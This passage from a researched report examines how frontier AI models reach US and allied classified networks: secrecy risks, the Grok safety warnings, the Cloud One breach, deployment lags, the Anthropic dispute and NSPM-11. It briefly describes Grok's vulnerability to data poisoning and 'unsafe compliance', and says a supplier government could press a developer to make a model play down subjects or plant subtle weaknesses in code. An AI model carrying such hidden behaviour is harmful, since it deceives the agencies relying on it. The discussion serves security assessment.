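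Retrieval has weaknesses too. It protects secrets only if the permissions on the library are right, and a good search tool will find a report that someone misfiled years ago and that no human would have stumbled on. Retrieval also keeps the model from finding links between compartments, which is one of the things intelligence agencies would most like a machine to do. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German it was "kind of a Catch-22". A model has to read more than is safe in order to be useful.

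In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans for secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data, a defense official told MIT Technology Review (2026). Until then models had answered questions about classified files but had not been trained on them. The official expected training to make the models more accurate at some tasks. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become part of the models, and the companies would come into closer contact with classified data. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, admit only company staff with clearances, and first test the models' performance with unclassified data.

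Those conditions protect the data from the company but don't solve Raymond's problem, which arises among people who all have clearances. An agency could solve it by restricting each model to people cleared for everything in its training files. That is easy enough for a model trained on one compartment, but a model trained on many would have very few permitted users. Training a separate model for each compartment instead would multiply the cost and the number of approvals. By September officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. That description does not show that classified training has begun, because developers can tune a model on unclassified manuals.

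The air gap is no help with any of this, because the person who might learn a forbidden secret is already inside it.

### The warnings about Grok

The risks described so far apply to any commercial model. The dispute over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is about whether officials should trust it less than its rivals.

In a classified review of several language models in November 2024, the National Security Agency found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Anthropic's Claude, according to people interviewed for The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). Some parts of the Pentagon avoided Grok as a result. The Pentagon's AI office had also declined to pursue it under President Biden. Officials there could not easily trace Grok's training data, thought its guardrails were weak, and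 believed xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults).

The Trump administration took a different view. In July 2025 the same office gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Warnings about Grok continued inside the government. A team at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, circulated a report that found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok too readily did what users asked when it had no added safeguards. The agency had put xAI's logo on its testing site for federal employees but had not made Grok available there. At the Pentagon, Matthew Johnson's responsible AI team sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. Johnson resigned in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought,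 according to people familiar with the matter.

None of this stopped the deployment. In late February, Axios reported that the Pentagon and xAI had agreed to use Grok in classified systems. In March, Warren asked Hegseth what would prevent Grok from leaking military information, and whether the department had put it through the usual testing. On May 1 the Pentagon named SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, as one of the eight companies that would supply AI for classified networks. In another letter on July 6, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon still had not given Congress a meaningful account of its testing or safeguards. Grok became available on GenAI.mil eight weeks later.

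The two agencies replied publicly in general terms and did not address the specific complaints. A GSA official said the agency evaluates models rigorously and had followed its procedures, and a Pentagon spokesman said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board. Outsiders would find it hard to judge the complaints, since the NSA's review is classified and press accounts of it rest on anonymous sources. The review is also two years old, and xAI has released several newer models since, so its findings may no longer hold, and it is possible that nobody has checked whether they do.

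Some of the criticism has little to do with secrets. Grok's antisemitic posts and sexual images of children are serious failures that reflect badly on the company's controls, but they are little evidence of whether an isolated copy would leak. The complaints about untraceable training data and thin red teaming are more relevant, as is the claim, from people who had reviewed Grok for the government, that it is unusually vulnerable to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. If a model has such a flaw, an air-gapped copy brings it onto the classified network, where the vendor and outside researchers are less able to notice it.

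Officials also found Grok useful for imitating an adversary in war games, perhaps because it goes along so readily with what users ask. A model that is a poor choice for summarizing intelligence can still be good at playing the enemy, and a single approval for "classified use" does not distinguish between these tasks. The NSA's review also counts against a blanket ban, since it found that at least one commercial model did not raise the same concerns.

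### The Cloud One breach

Keeping a model in a government-approved cloud protects officials' questions only if the cloud is secure. In 2023, the DoD Inspector General cast doubt on the approvals of five cloud systems. That same year, the managers of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, publicly claimed a "100 per cent success rate" against a "staggering" number of attempted intrusions.

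On November 27, 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's flagship computing platform. Its report, which also ran on AsiaOne as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), relied on five anonymous sources. Cloud One uses commercial clouds from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google to run Air Force applications for tasks ranging from pay to tracking bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. One source said the hackers used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the layer from which administrators manage the rest of the platform. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything.

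An Associated Press account the next day, ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), quotes a person familiar with the incident who called it a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical systems. One of Reuters' sources had called it "a big deal". Both could be right, because intruders can reach a powerful set of controls and do little with them. The Air Force has declined to say which version is closer to the truth.

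The timing is more worrying than either description. The AP's source put the intrusion in early 2026, and Reuters' sources said the Air Force discovered it while upgrading the system, in the month or so before the story. If both are right, the intrusion went unnoticed for at least half a year. In DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026), Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer until 2021, said the service should be able to detect such intrusions "in minutes". He and Taylar Rajic, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought the hackers probably hadn't needed AI.

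The Air Force's response also blocked updates to applications already running on the platform, so staff could not install fixes just as companies were disclosing a new batch of serious software flaws. Updates to a chatbot on such a platform would presumably be blocked too.

The Cloud One breach is strong evidence against treating "approved" as "safe". It is much weaker evidence about the security of air-gapped networks. Rajic reasonably asked how well the Pentagon protects its classified systems if hackers could get into this one so easily, but an attacker has far fewer ways into a network with no internet connection. The breach also adds little to the case against chatbots in particular. The data at risk were personnel and logistics records that the Air Force would have kept in the cloud anyway, so banning every chatbot in 2023 would not have protected them. A chatbot does, however, add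 a record of what officials were asking and why, stored with the rest of the data.

### Whether bans push staff to unapproved tools

Critics of the bans commonly reply that they make spillage worse. If staff have a useful tool on their phones and nothing like it at their desks, some will retype their work into the phone, where no security officer can see it. An approved tool at least keeps the text on a system the agency can monitor. Chaillan was an early critic of the Space Force's pause, according to EEDesignIt's *Space Force Issues Temporary Ban on Generative AI Solutions*. He also had a commercial interest, having founded Ask Sage, a chatbot platform for government users.

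The argument is plausible for an ordinary office but weaker for a secure facility, where phones aren't allowed inside and an analyst would have to remember the problem until they got home. There is little direct evidence from either setting. Gottumukkala's case doesn't fit the pattern, because he asked for permission and got it.

A short list of public incidents doesn't show whether bans on commercial chatbots prevented a great deal or nothing. Nobody records it when a ban stops someone from pasting a maintenance schedule into ChatGPT, or when that person uses a phone to do it instead. Agencies also have good reason to keep the worst spillages secret.

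The mechanisms are a better guide. They support the bans on putting government data into public chatbots, but they do not show that staff should have had no chatbot at all. The Space Force's approach was hardest to defend on this point, because its 30-day pause was still in force the following summer, and people have more to gain from using an unapproved tool the longer they go without an approved one.

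## Deployment records: when frontier models reached classified clouds

A government can truthfully say it "has" a frontier model when a company has announced a deal, when engineers have installed the model on a closed network, when an official has approved it, or when someone is using it. The public record is good on announcements but poor on use.

The table gives the main dates for US defense and intelligence networks. Some entries rest on a vendor's word.

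| Date | Model or service | Network | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4, through Microsoft | Top Secret cloud | Installed, awaiting approval |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's models, through Microsoft | IL4 and IL5 | Approved |
| November 2024 | Claude 3 and 3.5, through Palantir and Amazon | IL6 | Announced as available |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o, through Microsoft | Top Secret cloud | Approved |
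| February 2025 | OpenAI's models, through Microsoft | IL6 | Approved, but not announced until April |
| June 2025 | Claude Gov | Classified networks | In use, according to Anthropic |
| August 2025 | Gemini, on Google's air-gapped cloud | Customers' own closed sites | On sale |
| December 2025 | Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil (IL5) | Open to all staff |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's models, directly from OpenAI | Classified cloud | Contract agreed |
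| May 2026 | Products of eight companies | IL6 and "IL7" | Agreements announced, no dates |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok | GenAI.mil (IL5) | Open to all staff |
| September 2026 | GenAI.mil for secret, top-secret and special-access work | Classified networks | Still planned |

### GPT-4 and the top-secret cloud

OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on March 14, 2023. Almost fourteen months later, on May 7, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had installed the model in its air-gapped Top Secret cloud. Pentagon officials could not use it there until it was accredited, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). William Chappell, one of Microsoft's technology chiefs, said at a Washington trade show that the tools people were using around him were "now available" for top-secret work, but he wouldn't predict when accreditation would come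 because "the government has a say".

Microsoft announced the approval eight months later in *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), dated January 16. It allowed the company's Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, to operate at Top Secret under ICD 503, the intelligence agencies' rule for approving systems. Microsoft's example model was now GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released on May 13, 2024, six days after Chappell's announcement.

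| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's release to its installation | March 14, 2023 | May 7, 2024 | 420 days |
| Installation to approval of the service | May 7, 2024 | January 16, 2025 | 254 days |
| GPT-4's release to approval of the service | March 14, 2023 | January 16, 2025 | 674 days (22 months) |
| GPT-4o's release to approval of the service | May 13, 2024 | January 16, 2025 | 248 days (8 months) |

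The end dates are those of Microsoft's announcements, so the real intervals may be a little shorter.

The last two rows are both release lags, one measuring the wait for a model like GPT-4 and the other the age of the model that arrived. An analyst whose agency had no other chatbot waited 22 months for anything like GPT-4 to become available by this route. The model that arrived was only eight months old because Microsoft had brought in a newer one in the meantime. It was no longer OpenAI's best, because in December 2024 the company had released to its paying customers the full version of o1, which works through a problem at length before answering.

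The first two rows are more surprising because about 62% of the 22 months had passed before Microsoft announced that it had a system for the government to accredit. That split is rough, since some of the security work probably began earlier. But even if an official had signed the approval on the day of Chappell's announcement, the lag would have been almost fourteen months. Building a closed copy of a commercial AI service takes time, and Washington Technology's *Microsoft's Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* traces the company's ambition to build one back to 2021. Faster approvals alone could not have brought GPT-4 to top-secret users within a few weeks of its release.

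Microsoft may be able to add new model versions without a new approval. Officials approved a service, and Microsoft named GPT-4o only as an example of what it offered. This is weak evidence, though, because GPT-4o arrived before the approval.

Azure OpenAI Service was approved for top-secret networks before secret ones, so a model need not be cleared in order of classification. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) reports that DISA cleared the service for secret networks (IL6) in early February 2025 and that Microsoft announced this on April 16. The clearance came about 23 months after GPT-4's release, though counting from the announcement would give 25. DISA had approved the service for IL4 and IL5 in September 2024, 18 months after the release.

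None of these approvals gave analysts a chat interface. Azure OpenAI is mainly a service for developers, so an agency or contractor still had to build an application on it and get that application approved. Phillips names the data-analysis company Palantir as an early adopter in both classified clouds. He also mentions a Scale AI project to help two military commands draft operations plans. These examples suggest that particular offices would soon have a model for particular jobs, but they give little indication of how many people could ask a model their own questions.

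### Claude, Gemini and the 2025 contracts

Anthropic moved faster by running its Claude models on platforms that officials had already approved. In June 2024 it offered two of its Claude 3 models through Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence community, less than four months after their public release. It left out Opus, the strongest of the three. That November, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that Claude 3 and 3.5 were available in Palantir's software at IL6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model, had been public for under five months. Fortune (2026) credits the deal with making Claude one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks.

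Some of the difference between Claude's five months and GPT-4's 23 was probably a real improvement. Palantir and Amazon supplied the secure software and the cloud, so Anthropic didn't have to build either. But the Claude dates come from the companies' announcements, which did not give the day an official approved the model. GPT-4o, which took about nine months to reach IL6, is a fairer comparison for a later model on an existing platform.

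In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers only. The company said agencies at the highest level of national security were already using them. Statements about use are rare in these records, but this one came from the seller and included no start date or number of users. A release lag can't be calculated for Claude Gov because it was never released publicly. Anthropic had trained these models to refuse less often when given classified material, so officials may have had a better tool for that kind of work than the public did.

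One edition of Google Distributed Cloud lets agencies keep the servers in their own buildings, with no connection to Google or the internet. In August 2025, Google made its Gemini models generally available on that edition, meaning that customers could order them. The first reports of a Pentagon deal to use Gemini for classified work came at the end of April 2026, when Reuters (2026) relayed a report in The Information that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". OpenAI and xAI already had deals for classified use.

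Contracts are an even poorer guide to access. The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 and gave xAI, Google and Anthropic contracts with the same ceiling within weeks, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Google's model reached ordinary staff on the Pentagon's unclassified portal about five months later, while OpenAI's took 14 months, xAI's took more than 13, and Anthropic's never became available there.

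OpenAI's models entered Microsoft's classified clouds in early 2025, but OpenAI made no agreement of its own for classified work until February 27, 2026. The company explained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had held back because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready".

Under that agreement, OpenAI would provide its models only through a cloud, which ruled out copies on disconnected devices in the field. In an update on March 2, the company added that the department's intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use the service without a new agreement. Many of the people who work in secure facilities all day belong to those agencies, so OpenAI's entry into the Pentagon's classified networks did not give them access, though they might still have reached its models through Microsoft.

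### GenAI.mil and the 30-day target

The biggest change for ordinary staff came on an unclassified network. On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini for Government, which the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) called "the first of several frontier AI capabilities." Staff could now use a model through a web page without needing a developer to build them an application. They could also use controlled unclassified information, because the portal had IL5 approval.

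Many workers did not know the rollout was coming. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing DefenseScoop's reporting, recounts that a pop-up appeared on their screens with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link. People in at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether it was a hacking attempt, so they had access before they believed they did.

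On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that called for the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Under the heading "AI Model Parity", he wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told its AI office to arrange deliveries with vendors to meet the 30-day target, and made the ability to meet it a "primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. He also wanted GenAI.mil to offer leading models at all classification levels.

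This was extremely ambitious compared with the earlier record. GPT-4o took more than eight times as long to reach approved use at Top Secret, even though its platform was already in place. Hegseth accepted that moving quickly carried risks, writing in the Department of War's memorandum to its senior leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth also asked for updates "across all echelons" without saying whether the 30-day target applied separately to each network. If a new model reached the unclassified portal in three weeks and the secret network in a year, the AI office could plausibly report that it had met the target. The office was to report its deployment speeds to the deputy secretary every month, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish them.

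Hegseth included another buying rule that could work against the first. It gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract, and it directed the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon needs as many leading developers as possible to sell to it so that it can have the newest models, and this rule made it harder for one of them to do so.

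### Losing Claude

By early 2026, Claude was in use on classified networks as part of the tools Palantir supplied for Maven, a Pentagon AI system that helps commanders interpret intelligence and choose targets. Anthropic's contract terms barred using the model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes and asked Anthropic to drop both limits, but the company refused.

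Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are too unreliable to run weapons without a human and that mass AI surveillance is incompatible with democracy. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command, rather than a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, also told CNBC that the department had learned it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", which Breaking Defense took as thinly veiled criticism of Anthropic.

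In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and finish phasing them out by the end of September. The Pentagon then formally named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and told personnel to remove the company's products from all national security systems.

OpenAI reached its classified agreement the same week as Trump's order, so the Pentagon had a willing replacement for Claude almost immediately, but moving the work took much longer. Eight companies signed up for classified networks in May. According to Breaking Defense, a Pentagon spokesperson said some were already under contract while others were still settling the details. In September, almost seven months after the order, officials were still preparing to move the last classified work off Claude and hoped to finish by October.

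That long handover meant Maven users did not lose their model overnight, as they might have if Anthropic or the government had switched it off. They still had to change models for reasons unrelated to Claude's performance. However, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban, apparently because officials wanted that particular model so much.

Everyone else had been about to get Claude at work. When GenAI.mil opened, officials said Claude would join it, but the dispute ended that plan, as Vincent recounts. A Pentagon employee could still pay for Claude at home. This part of the capability gap came from a disagreement over contract terms and would have existed even on an entirely unclassified network.

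Michael's point about relying on one supplier is sound, and the seven months are decent evidence for it. But excluding a supplier was not necessarily a good remedy, because the Pentagon would have been even less dependent on any one company if it had added OpenAI and Google while keeping Claude. OpenAI itself told the government that it opposed the supply-chain designation, and asked it to offer the same contract terms to every AI company.

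The courts have split over the designation. In late August a federal district judge in California called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a separate law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld that designation 2–1. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

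The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That argument is stronger for a model in a connected cloud than for an air-gapped one, which the vendor cannot change or turn off remotely. Before delivery, though, a vendor can still train a model to refuse certain work, and it can later decline to supply the next version. Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, the Pentagon could keep choosing other suppliers.

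### The June memorandum, NSPM-11

Hegseth's 30-day target applied only to the Pentagon. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a wider order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also covers intelligence agencies such as the CIA. It replaced President Biden's memorandum on the same subject, NSM-25.

In the passage most relevant to access, Trump gave the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with intelligence offices 120 days, until October 3, to revise how they buy AI. The new procedures were to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors quickly, "closing the capability gap" between the tools the public can use and those national security staff have. This is an unusually plain admission by a president that the gap existed. He did not say how small it had to become or ask the agencies to publish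 their revised procedures. He also told agencies to make frontier models available "without delay", which sounds stricter than 30 days but is harder to check.

Faster purchasing would solve only part of the problem, since a purchased model still needs security approval for each network. Other parts of the order may matter more. Officials had 90 days to plan how every national security agency would get enough computing power, including high-security AI data centers. Most of the delay with GPT-4 came before the model was installed, so adding capacity inside the closed networks could save more time than buying models faster. Trump also asked for standard methods of testing AI and for exchanges through which agencies could share models across separate networks, both within 120 days. If agencies trust each other's tests, those measures could reduce the repeated reviews that slow a model's spread.

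The memorandum also includes rules that plainly come from the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The White House wanted several suppliers so that no single one could cut off access, but these rules also give officials a reason to drop a supplier.

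The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as a way to put the best AI into the hands of "America's warfighters and intelligence professionals" while ensuring responsible use. Rocco, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the updated military policies and the effort to bring in technical talent in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

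Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, made the fullest case for the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. He argues that the government depends on a technology it did not build and cannot easily do without, and that the memorandum manages that dependence sensibly. Under it, agencies use several rival suppliers, so that they don't depend too heavily on any one, and develop their own ways of testing what they buy. He does not think the memorandum settles who decides which uses are off limits, and he wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law.

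Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than Trump's rhetoric suggests, particularly on keeping human commanders accountable. He questions whether this administration will follow its own rules and how the United States benefits from depriving itself of the technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, likewise told Breaking Defense that he did not see the memorandum as "a dramatic break", and approved of its provisions on testing and control.

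Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that Trump's memorandum had no equivalent of the framework issued with Biden's, which banned some uses of AI and required extra checks on others (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

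EPIC's description of the text is accurate. The memorandum includes a promise to respect civil liberties but no list of prohibited or high-risk uses. Trump also ordered a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex, so the safeguards may have reappeared elsewhere in some form. The claim of continuity is more convincing for the goals than for the procedures that would enforce them.

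Neither the order's supporters nor its critics offer much evidence on whether it will narrow the gap. Nguyen's point about suppliers comes closest, since having several should make a sudden loss of access less likely. But the critics mostly discuss what officials may do with a model once they have it, and the supporters mostly assume that an instruction to move quickly will lead to quick deployment.

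### How the target has fared

ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil is the best public test of the Pentagon's new pace of deployment. The Department of War (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*) and OpenAI announced it in February 2026, when work began on a version for controlled unclassified information. Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026) reports that an OpenAI manager told a conference on June 16 that it would go live "extremely soon", with a broader announcement in early July. On July 6, ExecutiveGov (2026) was still reporting that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, planned to bring new models to the portal.

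Staff finally got ChatGPT on August 31. That was 203 days after the announcement and around eight weeks later than OpenAI had expected.

A former defense official described the preparation to Tucker as "arduous". Engineers have to find enough computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask of it. While DISA builds this environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might break in or the model might get out. By this account, the work involved much more than waiting for formal approval, but the official did not say which step caused the delay.

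A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that GenAI.mil was offering a version of GPT-5.4 and would "soon" have GPT-5.6, the company's latest. Defense One reported that federal agencies had been able to get GPT-5.4 through Amazon's government cloud since the first half of June, so the model was at least 76 days old when it reached the portal, more than twice the Pentagon's limit. It was probably older, because the public likely had it before government customers did.

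This test is somewhat harsh because a company's first version on a new platform takes more work than later updates, and Hegseth's target was about keeping models current once the arrangements were in place. How quickly GPT-5.6 followed GPT-5.4 would be a better measure, but the only timing given for GPT-5.6 is "soon." Grok opened on the portal the same day, but its lag can't be calculated because the Pentagon's description, repeated in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, lists reasoning modes and other features without a version number.

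Features also lagged. The military's ChatGPT began with chat, files, projects and customized assistants, and the Pentagon promised more "over time". It also had an "Offline Search capability", which is useful for research but draws its citations from stored information that someone has to refresh. An official judging AI by this version would be using an older model and fewer tools than paying customers had.

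There is less documentation for classified networks. The May agreements listed companies rather than models, and the eight companies supply different things. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run clouds, Nvidia designs chips and publishes open models, and Reflection is a startup that Nvidia backs. Breaking Defense reported that the eight companies' AI was "now approved" for IL6 and IL7, but the Pentagon did not specify when anyone could use it. "Approved" probably meant that the department had accepted the companies as suppliers, since some of them had not finished negotiating. Completed security reviews for all the products would also have been a remarkable change from GPT-4, which was approved 254 days after it was installed.

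In September, four months after those agreements, officials said that versions of GenAI.mil for secret, top-secret and special-access work were still to come. By then, the unclassified portal had had more than two million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Hegseth had asked for a first demonstration of each of his main AI projects within six months of January 9. GenAI.mil had already met that requirement when he set it, but only at the lowest of the classification levels he wanted it to cover.

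Some people on classified networks did have frontier models by that time. Claude had been running in Maven, and the Pentagon planned to move that work elsewhere within weeks, so it must have expected replacements to be ready. But a model inside Maven serves Maven's users, for the tasks its designers had in mind. Under the approvals in place since early 2025, an analyst in another office might have had a good application built on Microsoft's service, an old model with a short list of permitted uses, or nothing.

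## Comparison with allied countries

Britain, Australia, Germany, France and NATO also keep classified information on closed networks, but FedRAMP, DISA's guides and ICD 503 do not bind them. The public record suggests that their analysts got frontier models later than American analysts did, and that many still do not have them. If US procedures were the main barrier, allied analysts should have had the models first.

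The table lists the main arrangements. A contract for a cloud counts only as a plan until someone reports using a model on it.

| Where | Supplier and date | Security | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Ministry of Defence | Google, September 2025 | Air-gapped cloud | Possible under the contract, use not confirmed |
| GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 | Amazon, reported October 2021 | Cloud for classified material | Not disclosed |
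| Australian defense and intelligence agencies | Amazon, July 2024 | Top Secret cloud | Planned at most, cloud due by 2027 |
| German armed forces | Google, May 2025 | Air-gapped cloud | Planned at most, sites due by the end of 2027 |
| French armed forces ministry | Mistral, January 2026 | French-controlled infrastructure | A domestic model instead |
| NATO's JATEC center | Google, November 2025 | Air-gapped cloud for classified work | Planned, use not confirmed |
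| NATO's operational command | Palantir, March 2025 | NATO's classified network | Mistral and Meta models supported |
| NATO's cyber defenders | OpenAI, reported November 2026 | No classification level reported | In use |

### What each ally has bought

Britain's defense ministry has a £400 million contract for Google Distributed Cloud, which Computer Weekly dates to September 2025. Google Cloud had won approval that May to hold US Secret data on the same product, and it already had a Top Secret accreditation. US officials had therefore examined the product before Britain bought it, though British officials still had to accept the risk for their own networks. The contract lets the ministry run Gemini behind an air gap, but it is not evidence that anyone there has used it.

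The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that the British intelligence agencies GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 would keep classified material in an Amazon cloud located in Britain. This was more than a year before ChatGPT, so they were buying storage and computing power. Amazon's cloud can also host language models, but the agencies say very little about what they run on it.

Australia announced its Top Secret cloud in July 2024. Amazon's local subsidiary was to build three data centers for at least A$2 billion and have them working by 2027. Amazon had opened a similar cloud for US intelligence agencies in 2014. Most of the gap of more than a decade between the two clouds exists because Australia ordered its cloud ten years after the American one opened, and not because of the speed of security assessments.

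Germany is on a similar schedule. BWI, the company that runs the German armed forces' computer systems, signed a contract with Google in May 2025 for two physically separate air-gapped sites.

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving the military and several public research bodies access to models from Mistral, a Paris company, on infrastructure that France controls. The ministry's AI agency oversees the work. As with the Pentagon's contracts, the terms of access don't show who is actually using the models.

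NATO has two classified systems that can run language models. Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract to supply an air-gapped cloud for the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC), a NATO-Ukrainian body in Poland that studies lessons from Russia's war. It said integration would follow "in the coming months". JATEC will have at most 74 staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025), so few people will benefit directly even when the integration is finished.

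The other system is NATO's version of Maven, which Palantir supplies. It reached full operational capability on June 22, 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. By then NATO's own Security Accreditation Board had cleared it for the alliance's classified network. NATO had bought the software about fifteen months earlier, in March 2025, and no American authorizing official was involved in the process. Staff tested the system in several exercises before it reached full capability. In one of them, Steadfast Deterrence 2026, it automated parts of the script and the opposing side's responses, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*.

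The center says the software can support any AI model, and names Mistral's and Meta's as examples. Neither company makes the strongest models. NATO plans to add others, which raises the question of whether the accreditation covers a new model or the board must do another review. US officials face the same question over "significant" changes.

### When the supplier answers to another government

A US agency that installs a closed copy of an American model has to consider what the company might do, while a German agency that does the same also has to consider what the US government might do.

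If a German officer asked the public version of a model how Europe would manage a withdrawal of US troops, the question would go to an American company, which a US court could order to hand over its records. An air-gapped copy avoids this problem by keeping the question in Germany, provided that people Germany trusts run the servers and control what goes in and out.

When an allied country buys an American AI model, the developer finishes training it before delivery. The US government could in principle press the developer to make the model play down certain subjects or write computer code with a subtle weakness. There is no public evidence that it has done this to an ally, but the buyer can't rule it out by testing, because a tester would have to guess which questions set off the behavior.

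The supplier's government can also block later deliveries. If the United States banned exports of newer models, chips or repair services, an ally's air-gapped copy would normally keep working, but it would fall further behind the newest releases for as long as the ban lasted.

The US government takes this kind of risk seriously when it is the customer, as it did in its case against Anthropic. An ally could make the same argument about any American developer, but has less power than the US government to address the risk.

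### Three ways around a foreign supplier

Britain, Germany and NATO have chosen the first answer, an American cloud under national control, which suppliers call a "sovereign" cloud. The equipment usually sits inside the country, and a local company often operates it. This option sacrifices the least model quality, because it provides Gemini, one of the best models available. However, Breaking Defense notes that the air-gapped version may lack some features of the online one. Users also get new models later, and the ally still depends on the United States for them.

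Security rules outside the United States also cause delays. Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, found "little consensus on what constitutes 'sovereign' cloud" across NATO, and said the disagreement delays purchases and makes it harder for systems to work together. Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) reports that Pierre Vandier, the French admiral whose command oversees JATEC, said in November 2026 that outdated security policies limited what classified information allies could share and held back NATO's use of AI. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in NATO's failings, so its account needs some caution, but the complaint fits what Jarnecki and Sylvia found.

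France has turned to a domestic model, which involves no foreign developer. French officials can ask Mistral to adapt a model to military work, and French law governs the company. However, Mistral's models are weaker than the best American ones. The difference may matter little for summarizing a maintenance report but a great deal for finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. France seems to recognize this, since its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has access to OpenAI's cyber models. Most allies could not copy France because they have no company like Mistral.

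The remaining option is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. An agency can run it on its own machines and retrain it on its own files, and nobody can take it back. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. They also come from China, so a NATO member has more reason to worry about the supplier's government. An agency that avoids Chinese models gives up more capability. The agency also needs its own chips and engineers, because it has no vendor to fix problems.

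A disadvantage of a few months is small compared with the wait for GPT-4 on the American top-secret cloud. An agency that already had the chips could start running an open-weight model much sooner, though it would still need accreditation. A medium-sized ally would probably do best to use an American model in a national cloud for most work and install an open-weight one alongside it in case deliveries stop.

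### Crossed Swords, November 2026

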